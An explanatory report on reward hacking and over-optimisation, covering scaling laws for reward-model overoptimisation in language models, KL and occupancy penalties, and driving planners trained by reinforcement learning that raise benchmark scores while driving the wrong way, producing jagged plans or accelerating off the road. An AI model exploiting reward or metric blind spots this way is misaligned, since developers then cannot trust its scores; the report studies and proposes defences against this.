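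The true reward can fall only if θ is larger than the angle between the proxy's direction and the wall's perpendicular, so a proxy closer to the true reward causes fewer falls. Karwowski and colleagues prove that the proxy gain per unit of movement never increases along the path. The angle between the proxy's direction and the perpendicular is therefore smaller at later walls, so a fall becomes more likely as training continues.

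### When to stop training

The same geometry gives a rule for stopping early. If developers know an upper bound on θ and scale the proxy to length 1, they should stop when the proxy gain per unit of movement drops below the sine of that bound. For a bound of 50° the threshold is 0.77, so training would stop at the wall where the gain is 0.5 and continue along the one where it is 0.94.

The rule guarantees that the true reward does not fall, but it often stops optimisation too soon. Suppose the first wall's perpendicular were still 30° from the proxy's direction, but on the side away from the true reward. Sliding along the wall would still add 0.5 to the proxy, but it would now add 0.98 to the true reward. Developers who know only the size of θ cannot tell the two walls apart, so they have to stop at both.

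In the small artificial environments of Karwowski and colleagues, the rule prevented every fall in true reward, but it also lost an average of 10% to 44% of that reward, depending on the environment. The loss was smallest in randomly generated environments, where the median loss was about 0.1%, and largest in a grid where the agent walks beside a cliff.

The rule would be difficult to apply to a car because developers would have to estimate visit frequencies in real traffic, which is expensive, and set an upper limit on θ without knowing the true reward. If the limit is too low, the guarantee no longer holds and the policy can do as badly as one trained without the rule.

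### Over-optimisation curves

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the rise and fall in language models. Human labels cost too much for an experiment of this size, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for the human raters. This "gold" model labelled pairs of answers, and smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learned from its labels. The experimenters then optimised against the smaller models and tracked the gold score. They found that two formulas fit the results:

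Best of n: R(d) = d × (α − β × d)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d × (α − β × log d)

R is the gain in the average gold score over the initial policy. The distance d is the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the initial one. The constants α and β come from fitting the curve to the data and differ between the two methods. A higher α means a faster gain, and a higher β means the gain turns into a loss sooner.

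For best of n, the gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls to zero at d = α/β. If α is 1 and β is 0.2, the peak gain is 1.25 at d = 2.5, which corresponds to picking the best of about 1,400 answers. Under the reinforcement learning formula, the gain peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

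Larger reward models had a lower β, so the gold score peaked later and higher. More training data also helped, but reward models of every size learned very little from fewer than about 2,000 comparisons.

Random noise alone would not explain the fall in the gold score. Suppose a learned reward is the gold score plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with the same variance. Picking answers with high learned rewards then selects partly for noise, so only half of the apparent gain is real, but the gold score still rises. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. Their experiment cannot show what happens when the labels don't reflect what people want, because it treats the gold model as correct by definition.

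The same problem occurs in *direct* alignment methods, which train a policy straight from preferred and rejected answers, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found similar curves for these methods, and the reinforcement learning formula fit them with about half the error of a quadratic curve.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) varied the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 and found that the peak gold gain grew with the square root of the logarithm of that number. Under this formula, each tenfold increase in data adds slightly less than the one before. A plain logarithm fitted almost equally well, so the exact formula is uncertain, but both imply that large amounts of extra data bring only modest gains.

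Collecting new labels during training and refitting the reward model also has diminishing returns. Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting the same distance d into k rounds adds β × d × log k to the final gold score, if α and β stay the same in every round. Going from one round to two would then help as much as going from two to four. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) also reports diminishing gains, and describes the rise and fall of the gold score as inevitable for a broad class of methods like best of n. This cannot hold for every flawed reward, since the gold score never falls in the noise example.

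*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) studied language models that act as judges. Judges that reasoned before answering did better on fixed test sets than judges that only gave an answer, but this advantage usually reversed once a policy was trained against them. Some partly trained judges also produced better policies than fully trained ones. If driving reward models behave the same way, developers who choose the one with the highest label accuracy could end up with a worse training signal.

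### Staying close to a reference policy

Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty worked no better than stopping early. At any given distance from the initial policy, the gold score was the same with or without the penalty, although they warn that this result may depend on their training settings. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that for language models, under standard assumptions, penalising changes in actions amounts to penalising changes in the situations reached, because each sequence of words produces a different text. The two penalties can differ for driving, since a car can reach the same position in many ways.

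Their bound in the previous section assumes a proxy that correlates with the true reward under a base policy (also called a reference policy). They count it as reward hacking when optimising such a proxy produces a policy with a lower true reward than the base policy.

A learned reward that fits its data well is a proxy that correlates with the true reward. If its mean squared error on the reference policy's driving is at most 10% of the true reward's variance, the correlation r between the two rewards on that driving is at least 0.9.

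However, the correlation between the proxy and the true reward can change with the policy. In the merging simulation, it is positive under human-like driving, but Pan and colleagues found that it was negative across runs of policies training on the proxy. Most of their other proxies stayed positively correlated with the true reward, and some policies exploited these too.

The bound guarantees less as the new policy moves away from the reference policy. The proxy consists of a part that follows the true reward and a remainder unrelated to it. Under the reference policy the remainder averages out, but a new policy can visit the situations where it is high more often. The more the visit frequencies change, the more the proxy can rise without any gain in true reward. The bound measures this change with χ², which grows quickly when a rare behaviour becomes common.

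Suppose the reference policy stops on the ramp in 0.1% of its driving. If the new policy does so in 1%, χ² is about 0.08, and at 10% it is about 9.8. With r = 0.9 and a proxy gain of one standard deviation, a true improvement is no longer guaranteed once the new policy stops in about 7% of its driving. Between 1% and 10%, the KL divergence increases 26-fold and χ² about 120-fold, so a χ² penalty rises more sharply when stopping suddenly becomes more frequent.

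Laidlaw and colleagues compared penalties on actions with penalties on occupancy, where occupancy was measured over situations alone or over situations and actions together. The table gives the median true reward in traffic over five training runs, using the best strength they found for each penalty.

| Training | True reward |
|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2,280 |
| Proxy without a penalty | −57,380 |
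| χ² penalty on situations only | −2,180 |
| KL penalty on actions | −1,330 |
| χ² penalty on actions | −1,290 |
| KL penalty on situations and actions | −1,250 |
| χ² penalty on situations and actions | −1,150 |
| Training on the true reward itself | −930 |

The best occupancy penalty achieved 84% of the improvement from training on the true reward, and the best action penalty achieved 73%. What the occupancy included also mattered, since the χ² penalty on situations alone barely beat the reference policy.

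The strength of the penalty mattered more than its type. With the best-performing penalty, the median true reward was −54,350 at one strength, −1,350 at twice that strength and −1,150 at four times that strength. Results at the middle strength varied so widely that some runs must still have failed. Weakening the penalty modestly can therefore bring back the blocked ramp.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, point out that choosing the best strength this way requires the true reward, which developers do not have. They also found that the policies still reached some situations the reference policy never visited. The network that estimates changes in occupancy had too little training, and training it for longer reduced these visits.

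Their alternative trains the policy to do as well as possible under the worst of all possible true rewards that have correlation r with the proxy. In tests that included the traffic simulator, this method achieved better worst-case rewards than the original and remained competitive on the actual true reward. The worst-case improvement is partly expected, because the method optimises worst-case reward directly. Developers still have to choose r, and Liu and colleagues left out trajectories that entered situations new to the reference policy, where the worst case has no limit.

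### Does a more capable policy exploit its reward more?

The study by Pan and colleagues supports this claim only in part. With four of the nine proxies, larger networks did not lower the true reward. With the Riverraid proxy that penalised shooting, larger networks even played better, because they steered more skilfully, survived longer and collected more points from checkpoints, although they shot less. However, some policies exploited a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level, where it could survive without shooting.

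A proxy can also be safe under one kind of optimisation pressure and unsafe under another. With the Riverraid proxy that gave smooth movement too little weight, larger networks did not lower the true reward, but longer training did. In traffic, when Pan and colleagues let the policy adjust its acceleration in finer steps, the proxy reward stayed about the same and the true reward dropped.

The glucose result depends on which objective is treated as the true reward. The proxy measured health risk, and the true reward was the cost to a patient with little money. Larger networks lowered the risk but used more insulin, which cost more than the avoided hospital visits would have. Laidlaw and colleagues used the same simulator but made health the true reward and the cost of insulin the proxy. By their standard, the larger networks in the first experiment had improved.

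Evidence from language models is mixed too. Gao and colleagues compared policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The gold score peaked at almost the same distance for both, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly identical. But two sizes are too few to establish a trend. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, smaller models relied more on simple features such as answer length.

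In the 2026 results on generative reward models, larger reward models led to better policies, and the gains continued even when the reward model was larger than the policy. A more capable reward model may therefore offset some of the risk of a more capable policy. Gao and colleagues caution that their curves may not hold for systems that can deliberately manipulate the reward model, which their 2022 models could not do.

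None of these experiments trained a car on a learned driving reward, since the traffic proxies were hand-written formulas and the learned rewards scored text. The experiments still show that success with a small or briefly trained policy is weak evidence about a stronger one, because the behaviour of small networks in the merging simulation gave little indication of how larger ones would behave. Pan and colleagues therefore argue against relying on extrapolation alone, and propose detectors that compare each new policy with a trusted one.

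## What happens when planners are trained to raise a driving benchmark score?

The score usually rises, but some aspects of the driving can get worse. In *When the Score Becomes the Target*, Zhu, Qu and colleagues studied planners whose developers had released one version trained by imitation and a later one trained by reinforcement learning. They compared each planner's two versions on the benchmark score and on separate measurements of the driving.

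Most of the rewards in this study are metrics that a program computes from the recorded positions of the road and other vehicles. The vision-language planners ReCogDrive (2 and 8 billion parameters) and NoRD both used PDMS as the reward. Qwen-Drive, also a vision-language planner, used a variant of PDMS that gives progress more weight and adds a reward for staying near the human driver's path. The results matter for learned reward models because developers often train those models to reproduce the same metrics.

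### How a plan becomes a score

NAVSIM's evaluator scores the path that the simulated car drives, not the plan itself. As *FPD-Drive* (2026) describes, the car is a simplified model, and a tracking controller steers it along the plan with ten updates a second. Zhu and colleagues write the whole process as

score = G(h(m(T(u))))

Here u is the plan, T is the controller's execution of it, m measures the driven path, h turns each measurement into a subscore, and G combines the subscores.

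Suppose the merging car plans to brake briefly at 4.5 m/s² to drop in behind the lorry. The controller smooths this to 3 m/s², which is what the evaluator measures. The comfort limit for braking is 4.05 m/s², so the plan gets full marks for comfort, the same as a plan that brakes gently. Comfort carries 2 of the 12 points in the PDMS average.

A difference between two plans can be lost at three points in this chain. The formula may omit a behaviour, a threshold may give different measurements the same subscore, or the controller may remove the difference before the evaluator measures it. Zhu and colleagues call these blind spots. They tested each one with controlled changes to plans, then checked whether the corresponding behaviour got worse in trained planners.

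### Omission: wrong-way driving

The first version of NAVSIM calculates a subscore for driving direction but gives it no weight in PDMS. The subscore is 1 if the car travels less than 2 metres against traffic within a second, 0.5 for 2 to 6 metres, and 0 beyond that.

Zhu and colleagues tested the omission by taking trajectories that followed the centre of the route and shifting them sideways by 1.75 or 3.5 metres without changing their speed. They kept only pairs in which both trajectories passed the collision and drivable-area checks, made almost the same progress, and had identical scores for time margin and comfort. They also checked lane directions against the map because some scenes are from Singapore, where people drive on the left.

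This left 42 pairs from 37 scenes. The shifted cars drove an average of 8.80 metres the wrong way, yet the mean difference in PDMS was 0.000019. When Zhu and colleagues recalculated the score with driving direction as a gate, the wrong-way trajectories scored 0.797 lower on average.

These pairs show that wrong-way driving can go unpenalised, but not that training leads to it. In the trained planners, the direction subscore fell from 0.980 to 0.967 for the smaller ReCogDrive and from 0.980 to 0.974 for the larger one, while PDMS rose for both. A fall of 0.013 is equivalent to about 13 more scenes in every thousand dropping from full marks to zero. The fall for Qwen-Drive was too small to distinguish from chance, and NoRD improved from 0.946 to 0.963. A behaviour omitted from the reward can therefore get worse, though other parts of the reward may happen to improve it.

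### Thresholds: comfort that almost never fails

The comfort subscore combines six pass-or-fail checks. Across 24 planner configurations and 12,146 test scenes, Zhu and colleagues found only 410 failures in 291,504 evaluations, or 0.14%. One of the six checks can never fail, because lateral acceleration is always zero in the simplified car model. For the human drivers and two of the planners, even the measurement closest to its limit averaged only about a third of that limit. Comfort therefore adds the same two points to nearly every plan that passes the gates.

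Thresholds also create ties between plans. Zhu and colleagues examined 800 candidate plans per scene from DiffusionDrive v2, another planner trained by reinforcement learning. In 274 of 450 difficult scenes, at least two plans tied for the highest PDMS, with an average of about 147 plans per tie. Some tied plans were nearly smooth, while others zigzagged.

Near a scoring threshold, a tiny change in the plan can have a large effect on the score. In *GWMDriveVLA*, Fu, Guo and colleagues (2026) sampled six plans per scene and used the official evaluator to select the best. This raised PDMS by 0.90 to 1.34 points out of 100, more than the 0.83 points separating the five best earlier planners. In one of their models, 42% of the gain came from 1.18% of scenes, in which the best and worst plans were within a metre of each other but their scores differed by at least 50 points.

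Progress is the only one of the five parts of PDMS that varies continuously. Once a plan passes every check, it can raise its score only by covering more distance along the route. Training can therefore keep increasing progress while reducing comfort and time margin, until one of them crosses its threshold.

Results from a second benchmark, nuPlan, show how a ride can get rougher below a comfort threshold. Zhu and colleagues tested a planner called Plan-R1 on nuPlan's 15-second closed-loop drives before and after reinforcement learning. With traffic that reacted to the car, the planner's overall score rose from 0.810 to 0.877, and it left the road less often. Its average peak forward or backward jerk also rose, from 0.845 to 1.051 m/s³, while its comfort subscore fell only from 0.996 to 0.987. The planner may well drive better overall, but a passenger would feel a change that barely affects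 the comfort subscore.

### Execution: a controller that smooths the plan

The third blind spot comes from the tracking controller. Zhu and colleagues measured how jagged a plan is by its heading jitter:

jitter = Σ |θᵢ₊₁ − 2θᵢ + θᵢ₋₁|

Each θ is the direction of travel, in radians, over one half-second interval of the plan. A steady bend has a jitter of 0 because the heading changes by the same amount from one interval to the next. If the heading alternates between 0 and 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees), each of the six terms is 0.2 and the jitter is 1.2.

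Smoothing DiffusionDrive v2's plans by replacing each intermediate position with the average of itself and its two neighbours removed 70% to 74% of the jitter, depending on the test set, but changed the mean PDMS by less than 0.01. In one scene, a visibly zigzagging plan scored 0.979, while the human driver's path scored 0.878.

The same happens with speed. After reinforcement learning, the peak acceleration in the smaller ReCogDrive's plans rose from 1.14 to 2.84 m/s², while the peak in the simulated driving rose only from 0.88 to 1.20 m/s². Qwen-Drive's plans stayed fairly smooth in direction, but their speed became uneven. When Zhu and colleagues evened out the speed along each path without changing its length, the largest speed change fell from 2.46 to 1.31 m/s², but PDMS changed by only 0.0002.

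A reward calculated after the controller therefore gives the planner little reason to produce a smooth plan. Whether this matters depends on the car, since a real car also has a controller. Zhu and colleagues accept that a planner and controller working well together is not evidence of a faulty benchmark.

### What reinforcement learning changed

The table compares each planner before and after reinforcement learning on the standard NAVSIM test set. PDMS here runs from 0 to 1. Lane keeping checks whether the car stays within half a metre of the route's centre line. Plan error is the largest distance between the plan and the path the controller drove.

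| Planner | PDMS | Direction | Lane keeping | Heading jitter (rad) | Plan error (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive-2B | 0.863 → 0.905 | 0.980 → 0.967 | 0.860 → 0.802 | 0.50 → 1.69 | 0.575 → 0.893 |
| ReCogDrive-8B | 0.869 → 0.903 | 0.980 → 0.974 | 0.857 → 0.832 | 0.64 → 1.56 | 0.583 → 0.982 |
| Qwen-Drive | 0.879 → 0.905 | 0.987 → 0.985 | 0.863 → 0.851 | 0.48 → 0.55 | 0.609 → 0.564 |
| DiffusionDrive v1 → v2 | 0.881 → 0.909 | 0.981 → 0.968 | 0.860 → 0.840 | 0.62 → 1.99 | 0.584 → 1.240 |
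| NoRD | 0.738 → 0.846 | 0.946 → 0.963 | 0.813 → 0.827 | 0.99 → 0.78 | 0.743 → 0.745 |

After training, the smaller ReCogDrive scored 0.042 higher in PDMS, but its heading jitter more than tripled. The larger version and DiffusionDrive changed in much the same way. Qwen-Drive's results were mixed, since the controller could follow its plans more closely than before.

NoRD improved on almost every measure, although it was trained with the same reward as ReCogDrive. One possible reason is that NoRD chooses from a fixed set of trajectories derived from human driving, so it cannot produce an arbitrary zigzag. Another is that it started from a much lower score and had more obvious mistakes to correct. Zhu and colleagues did not test either explanation separately. NoRD still had the lowest PDMS of the five after training.

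NoRD also illustrates how a subscore can be misread. Its reported progress rose by 0.091, which looks like faster driving, but its plans became slower and shorter. PDMS counts progress as zero when a plan fails a gate, so

average progress = share of plans that pass × average progress of those that pass

Training raised the score from 0.817 × 0.846 = 0.691 to 0.923 × 0.847 = 0.782. Nearly all of the gain came from plans that no longer crashed or left the road.

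In their own experiments on a ReCogDrive planner, Fu and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning raised PDMS and lowered extended comfort, a measure of how consistent successive plans are. The effect on robustness to poor camera images varied between planners. With motion blur, compression and noise that the planners had not trained on, Qwen-Drive's average loss fell from 3.39 points before reinforcement learning to 2.18 after it, while NoRD's rose from 0.30 to 0.77.

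### Changing how the car follows its plans

The NAVSIM scores above come from single plans, but a car on the road replans continually. Zhu and colleagues tested whether the gains hold when the planner replans repeatedly in WorldEngine, a simulator that renders new camera images as the car moves. The planner made a new plan every half second for four seconds, in 288 scenes selected because an earlier planner had failed in similar conditions.

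They ran every scene with NAVSIM's tracking controller and, separately, with trajectory playback, in which the simulator moves the car exactly to the position planned for half a second ahead and takes the car's new speed from the plan. The scenes, traffic, scoring and each planner's first plan stayed the same. The changes in the table were calculated from unrounded scores.

| Planner | PDMS with tracking controller | PDMS with playback |
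|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive-2B | 0.580 → 0.798 (+0.218) | 0.688 → 0.452 (−0.236) |
| ReCogDrive-8B | 0.628 → 0.786 (+0.158) | 0.690 → 0.490 (−0.200) |
| Qwen-Drive | 0.697 → 0.834 (+0.136) | 0.787 → 0.398 (−0.388) |
| NoRD | 0.462 → 0.648 (+0.186) | 0.516 → 0.672 (+0.156) |

Reinforcement learning helped three of the planners under the tracking controller but harmed them under playback. After this training, Qwen-Drive left the road in fewer scenes with the controller (27, down from 66) but in more with playback (111, up from 26). NoRD improved under both the controller and playback, as did TOAD, which searches for high-scoring plans while driving instead of retraining the planner.

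Playback is no more realistic than the controller, since no real car can jump exactly to its planned position. The reversal shows that the gain depends on both the planner and the controller, so it may not persist if developers change the controller.

The result has other limits. The drives were short and drawn from difficult scenes. The other vehicles did not react, although the same three planners also lost between 0.179 and 0.358 in an earlier playback test with reactive traffic. The study tested only one released model of each planner, so it does not show how much the results would vary if developers repeated the training.

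### How plans to slow down led to acceleration

When Zhu and colleagues kept Qwen-Drive's first plan fixed for the whole drive, switching from the controller to playback changed the reinforcement-trained version's score by only 0.005. Executing one plan differently was not enough to cause the reversal, so they looked at how the plans changed from one half second to the next.

Under playback, any change in the car's speed has two parts:

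change in speed = change the last plan intended + revision in the new plan

For example, suppose a plan has the car travelling at 6 m/s half a second from now and 5.5 m/s half a second after that. When the car reaches 6 m/s, the planner makes a new plan that has it travelling at 7.7 m/s half a second later, instead of 5.5. The original plan would have slowed the car by 0.5 m/s, but the revision adds 2.2 m/s, so the car speeds up by 1.7 m/s. The new plan may again show the car slowing down later, but if the planner keeps raising the planned speed for the next half second, the car never reaches the planned slowdown.

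In Qwen-Drive's playback runs, 82.6% of the plans made after reinforcement learning had the car slowing between the first and second half-seconds. Yet the average speed revision was +2.18 m/s, compared with −0.26 m/s before reinforcement learning. In 196 scenes, all seven revisions in the drive were upward, compared with one scene before reinforcement learning. In a scene that Zhu and colleagues chose to illustrate the failure, the car accelerated from 4.9 to 17.1 m/s in four seconds and left the road at a junction. The imitation-trained version stopped, then later went through the same junction at low speed.

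With the tracking controller, the average revision fell to +0.58 m/s. This may be because the controller filters out sudden speed changes that playback passes on to the next plan, but the experiment did not isolate this cause.

ReCogDrive failed differently under playback. Some of its plans had the car move forwards and then backwards within a second. Reinforcement learning raised the share of such plans from 17.9% to 36.2% for the smaller version and from 7.6% to 35.4% for the larger one. Among the smaller version's first plans, made before the car had moved, the share after training was only 6.3%, so testing single plans would have missed most of the problem.

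### Repairing the metric

One fix is to add the missing behaviours to the score, as EPDMS does. When Zhu and colleagues rescored the existing plans with EPDMS, the smaller ReCogDrive's gain shrank from 0.042 to 0.019. DiffusionDrive's gain fell from 0.029 to 0.003, which is indistinguishable from zero, while NoRD kept a gain of 0.097.

The full two-stage version of EPDMS is stricter and requires new plans for 450 recorded scenes and 5,462 synthetic ones. On this version, neither ReCogDrive nor Qwen-Drive showed a clear overall gain or loss, while NoRD gained 0.079. In the recorded scenes, extended comfort fell from 0.764 to 0.329 for the smaller ReCogDrive and from 0.813 to 0.342 for Qwen-Drive.

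This large drop in extended comfort has little effect on the total score. Extended comfort has a weight of 2 out of 16, so a drop of 0.436 lowers the total by at most 0.055. The smaller ReCogDrive also stayed on the road in 8% more of the recorded scenes, and because leaving the road reduces a scene's score to zero, each of those scenes can add close to a full point. Adding a behaviour to the score makes its decline visible in the subscores, but training may still worsen it to gain points elsewhere.

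Another repair is to replace pass-or-fail comfort with a continuous score. Zhu and colleagues rescored existing plans with three versions of such a score. On the difficult NAVSIM scenes, DiffusionDrive v2 kept between 65% and 97% of its lead over its predecessor, even though its plans were far more jagged. All three versions removed the pass-or-fail threshold but still measured comfort after the controller had smoothed the plan. A planner trained on a continuous comfort score might also behave differently from the planners tested.

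Developers can also change the training reward without changing the evaluation metric. *Driving Intents Amplify Planning-Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this for a Waymo benchmark in which people rate up to three trajectories per scene. The official score compares a plan with the rated trajectories at three and five seconds and keeps the best match. A plan could therefore deviate from the rated trajectories between those times, or a planner could learn to match whichever one is easiest. The training reward instead compares the plan with the rated trajectories at each second from one to five, and averages over them with weights that the planner cannot influence.

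### Constraints instead of gates

Training directly on a better metric can fail to raise even that metric. In *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026) trained a vision-language planner with EPDMS as its reward, and its EPDMS fell below that of the imitation-trained version it started from. This is a failure of optimisation, not reward hacking, because the original planner scored higher on the reward itself.

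The training method, GRPO, samples a group of plans for the same scene, here 16, and compares their rewards:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Training then makes plans with a positive advantage more likely. If all 16 plans leave the road, they all score 0 under EPDMS and the planner learns nothing from that scene. A plan that avoids a collision but still leaves the road also scores 0, so the improvement isn't rewarded.

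Girgis and colleagues replaced the gates with constraints. The planner maximises the weighted average of progress, comfort and the other non-gate terms, while aiming to pass each of three safety checks in 99% of cases:

objective = average reward − Σ λₖ × (failure rateₖ − 0.01)

The multiplier λₖ sets how strongly failures of check k count. It rises automatically while the failure rate exceeds 1% and falls when the rate is lower, so the emphasis in training shifts toward whichever check fails most often.

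The order in which the method combines and scales the parts also matters. If it adds them up before dividing by the standard deviation, a part that varies four times as much within the group has four times the influence, even when the multipliers are equal. Girgis and colleagues therefore normalised each part separately before applying the multipliers. The table gives their results on the difficult NAVSIM scenes. The three subscores are from the recorded scenes. PPO, another reinforcement learning method, uses a second network to predict future rewards.

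| Training | EPDMS, recorded scenes | EPDMS, synthetic scenes | No collision | On the road | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 0.651 | 0.444 | 0.953 | 0.789 | 0.836 |
| GRPO on EPDMS | 0.612 | 0.381 | 0.897 | 0.800 | 0.944 |
| GRPO on a sum with equal weights | 0.445 | 0.347 | 0.891 | 0.625 | 0.968 |
| Constrained GRPO, parts combined first | 0.743 | 0.436 | 0.955 | 0.887 | 0.868 |
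| Constrained GRPO, parts normalised first | 0.774 | 0.516 | 0.957 | 0.928 | 0.796 |
| Constrained PPO | 0.737 | 0.536 | 0.986 | 0.891 | 0.721 |

The planner trained on an equally weighted sum made the most progress and left the road most often. Both unconstrained methods in the table made more progress but also collided more. The constrained methods improved safety, though in the best-scoring version this reduced progress somewhat.

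No constrained version reached 99% for staying on the road in these scenes, which were harder than the training scenes. Girgis and colleagues also warn that developers have no clear way to choose the thresholds, and that one impossible constraint can stall progress on the others. Like every other reward, constraints cover only the behaviours that developers list, and none of the constraints here concerned jagged plans.

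Training a planner on a gated score can raise that score, as ReCogDrive and NoRD both showed with PDMS. In *HAD* (2026), a planner trained on PDMS reached an EPDMS of 87.8 out of 100, and treating the parts of the metric separately raised this to 88.6. This gain was much smaller than the one in the other study that separated the parts.

### What a learned reward inherits

The wrong-way trajectories and the correct ones have almost identical PDMS labels, so a reward model trained on those labels would learn to score them alike. The model would also have almost no examples of uncomfortable driving, since at a failure rate of 0.14%, only about 140 of 100,000 labels would be failures. Chen and colleagues left comfort out of their reward model's accuracy test for this reason. Because the labels describe the path the controller drove, the model would also learn to score a jagged plan as if it were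 smooth.

Zhu and colleagues compared two versions of the planner GTRS-Dense, one trained on expert driving and the other trained to reproduce computed scores. The second version's PDMS was 0.010 higher, but its direction subscore was 0.004 lower and its lane-keeping subscore was 0.009 lower. Its plans were about as smooth as the first version's. The inherited flaw was small, and much milder than in ReCogDrive.

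Computed and learned rewards can also be used together. In *Vault*, Xing, Ke and colleagues (2026) used the official evaluator to collect plans with a perfect score, then trained the planner on these alongside the human driver's path. A scorer trained to predict the official score picks the final plan from 1,024 candidates. A perfect score requires full marks for progress, so many of the perfect-score plans went further than the human driver had. The finished planner averaged 92.9 for progress and 99.0 for comfort, compared with 87.5 and 99.9 for human drivers. Without the perfect-score targets, its comfort was also 99.9. In two example scenes it overtook a vehicle that the human driver had followed, which PDMS counts as an improvement but a cautious passenger might not.

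Yang and colleagues warn that a combined score may rise because a planner exploits one easy part, and recommend examining each part separately. That advice also applies to learned rewards, but it cannot reveal problems with behaviour that no part measures. Chen and colleagues trained three planners on their learned reward, which raised the planners' PDMS by 1.2 to 1.6 points. Most of that reward's labels are parts of PDMS, so the gains are little evidence about the behaviours PDMS omits.

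A learned copy of PDMS also adds its own errors, such as misjudging from camera images which side of a threshold a plan falls on. A planner trained on the copy could exploit those errors as well as the flaws in PDMS.

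## Can a planner safely search for the trajectory a learned scorer likes best?

Searching improves the driving if the scorer stays accurate on the trajectories the search produces; otherwise, it makes the driving worse. In June 2026, Xu and colleagues published TOAD, a method that searches for high-scoring trajectories while the car drives. With one scorer, TOAD improved every planner they tested, but with another, it cut the strongest planner's score by more than half.

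### How TOAD searches

TOAD leaves the parameters of the planner and the scorer unchanged. It starts from the planner's own plan, which in NAVSIM consists of eight positions half a second apart. It converts the plan into eight accelerations and eight turning rates, because random changes to these 16 numbers still give a smooth path that a car could follow. Random changes to the positions themselves would give a jagged one. The search then uses the cross-entropy method:

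1. Draw 64 random variations of the controls. In the first round they spread around the planner's plan, about half as widely as the planner's own proposals do.
2. Convert each variation into a trajectory and have the scorer rate it.
3. Keep the eight best, called the elites.
4. Draw the next 64 variations around the average of the elites, with the same spread as the elites.

TOAD repeats this for five rounds, or 100 for planners that choose from a list of thousands of trajectories. It ranks the variations by

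scorer's rating − 0.5 × (squared distance from the planner's controls) − 0.05 × (violations of comfort limits)

Suppose the planner brakes at 1 m/s² to merge behind the lorry, and the elites in the first round brake at 1.6 m/s² on average. The next round then tries variations around 1.6. If only one of the 16 numbers changes, changing it by 0.6 subtracts 0.18 points and changing it by 2 subtracts 2 points, so a very different plan needs a much higher rating to be chosen.

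TOAD returns either the trajectory from the final average or the original plan, whichever has the higher rating after the comfort penalty. The car therefore never follows a plan rated lower than the planner's own, but it can follow a worse one if the ratings are wrong.

### Changing the scorer

Xu and colleagues ran the search with scorers from three planners. DrivoR generates new proposals for each scene, and its scorer learns to rate them. GTRS-A's scorer learns to rate a fixed list of thousands of trajectories, called a vocabulary. *SparseDriveV2* (Sun, Lin and colleagues, 2026) combines 1,024 path shapes with 256 speed profiles into a vocabulary of about 262,000 trajectories.

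The table shows EPDMS on NAVSIM's difficult two-stage test. The first number in each pair is for ranking, where the scorer only picks from the planner's existing proposals, and the second is for searching.

| Planner | Alone | DrivoR's scorer | GTRS-A's scorer | SparseDriveV2's scorer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iPad | 34.7 | 45.6 / 49.8 | 34.5 / 23.9 | 30.3 / 34.6 |
| Hydra-MDP | 40.9 | 37.3 / 49.7 | 40.3 / 38.1 | 9.5 / 29.6 |
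| DrivoR | 54.6 | 54.6 / 56.3 | 38.2 / 24.7 | 39.0 / 40.1 |

Hydra-MDP's proposed trajectories come from the same vocabulary that GTRS-A uses. Ranking them with GTRS-A's scorer gives a score of 40.3, almost as high as Hydra-MDP alone. The score drops to 38.1 when the search leaves that vocabulary. Testing the scorer only on trajectories from the vocabulary would miss this weakness.

DrivoR's score drops more sharply, but searching causes only part of the drop. Ranking DrivoR's proposals with GTRS-A's scorer already lowers its score from 54.6 to 38.2, and searching lowers it further to 24.7. With SparseDriveV2's scorer, all three planners do worse than they do alone, but searching beats ranking by 1.1 points for DrivoR, 4.3 for iPad and 20.1 for Hydra-MDP. This is probably because the search starts from the planner's own choice and stays near it, while ranking can pick any proposal. Unfamiliar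 trajectories can therefore mislead a scorer whether they come from a search or from another planner.

Of the three scorers, only DrivoR's improved on the planners. For iPad, most of the gain came from ranking the existing proposals better. For Hydra-MDP, ranking the existing proposals with DrivoR's scorer lowered the result, so the gain came from new trajectories.

### Why did only one scorer work?

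Xu and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from the training data. A scorer trained on a fixed vocabulary of trajectories never receives labels for any others, so its training doesn't ensure that it rates them sensibly. DrivoR's scorer instead learns to rate the trajectories its planner generates during training, which vary continuously.

This explanation is a hypothesis, because nobody trained the same scorer in both ways and the three scorers differ in other respects. GTRS had some protection against this problem. According to Sun and colleagues, it combines its vocabulary with newly generated proposals, and its developers randomly left out parts of the vocabulary during training to make the scorer more robust. Either these measures were not enough for a free search, or something else about the scorer matters.

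Scorers can be very good at choosing from a fixed vocabulary of trajectories. SparseDriveV2 reaches a PDMS of 92.0 and also does well on Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark. Sun and colleagues found that enlarging Hydra-MDP's vocabulary from 1,024 to 16,384 trajectories raised its EPDMS on the standard test from 85.0 to 87.4. In that experiment, the scorer was trained on the added trajectories each time the vocabulary grew. A planner's high benchmark score is therefore little evidence that its scorer can guide a search.

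### Keeping the search close to the plan

Even with DrivoR's scorer, the search needed restrictions. On a small validation set, removing the penalty for deviating from the planner's controls lowered performance by 4.5 points with DrivoR and 4.1 with iPad. Widening the spread of turning rates in the search to at least four times the usual lowered it by 3.1 and 7.3 points, respectively.

iPad's EPDMS also fell when the search ran longer than five rounds, a pattern much like the over-optimisation curves for language models. Xu and colleagues attribute the decline to differences between the scorer and EPDMS. For example, the scorer does not predict extended comfort, which depends on how well successive plans agree.

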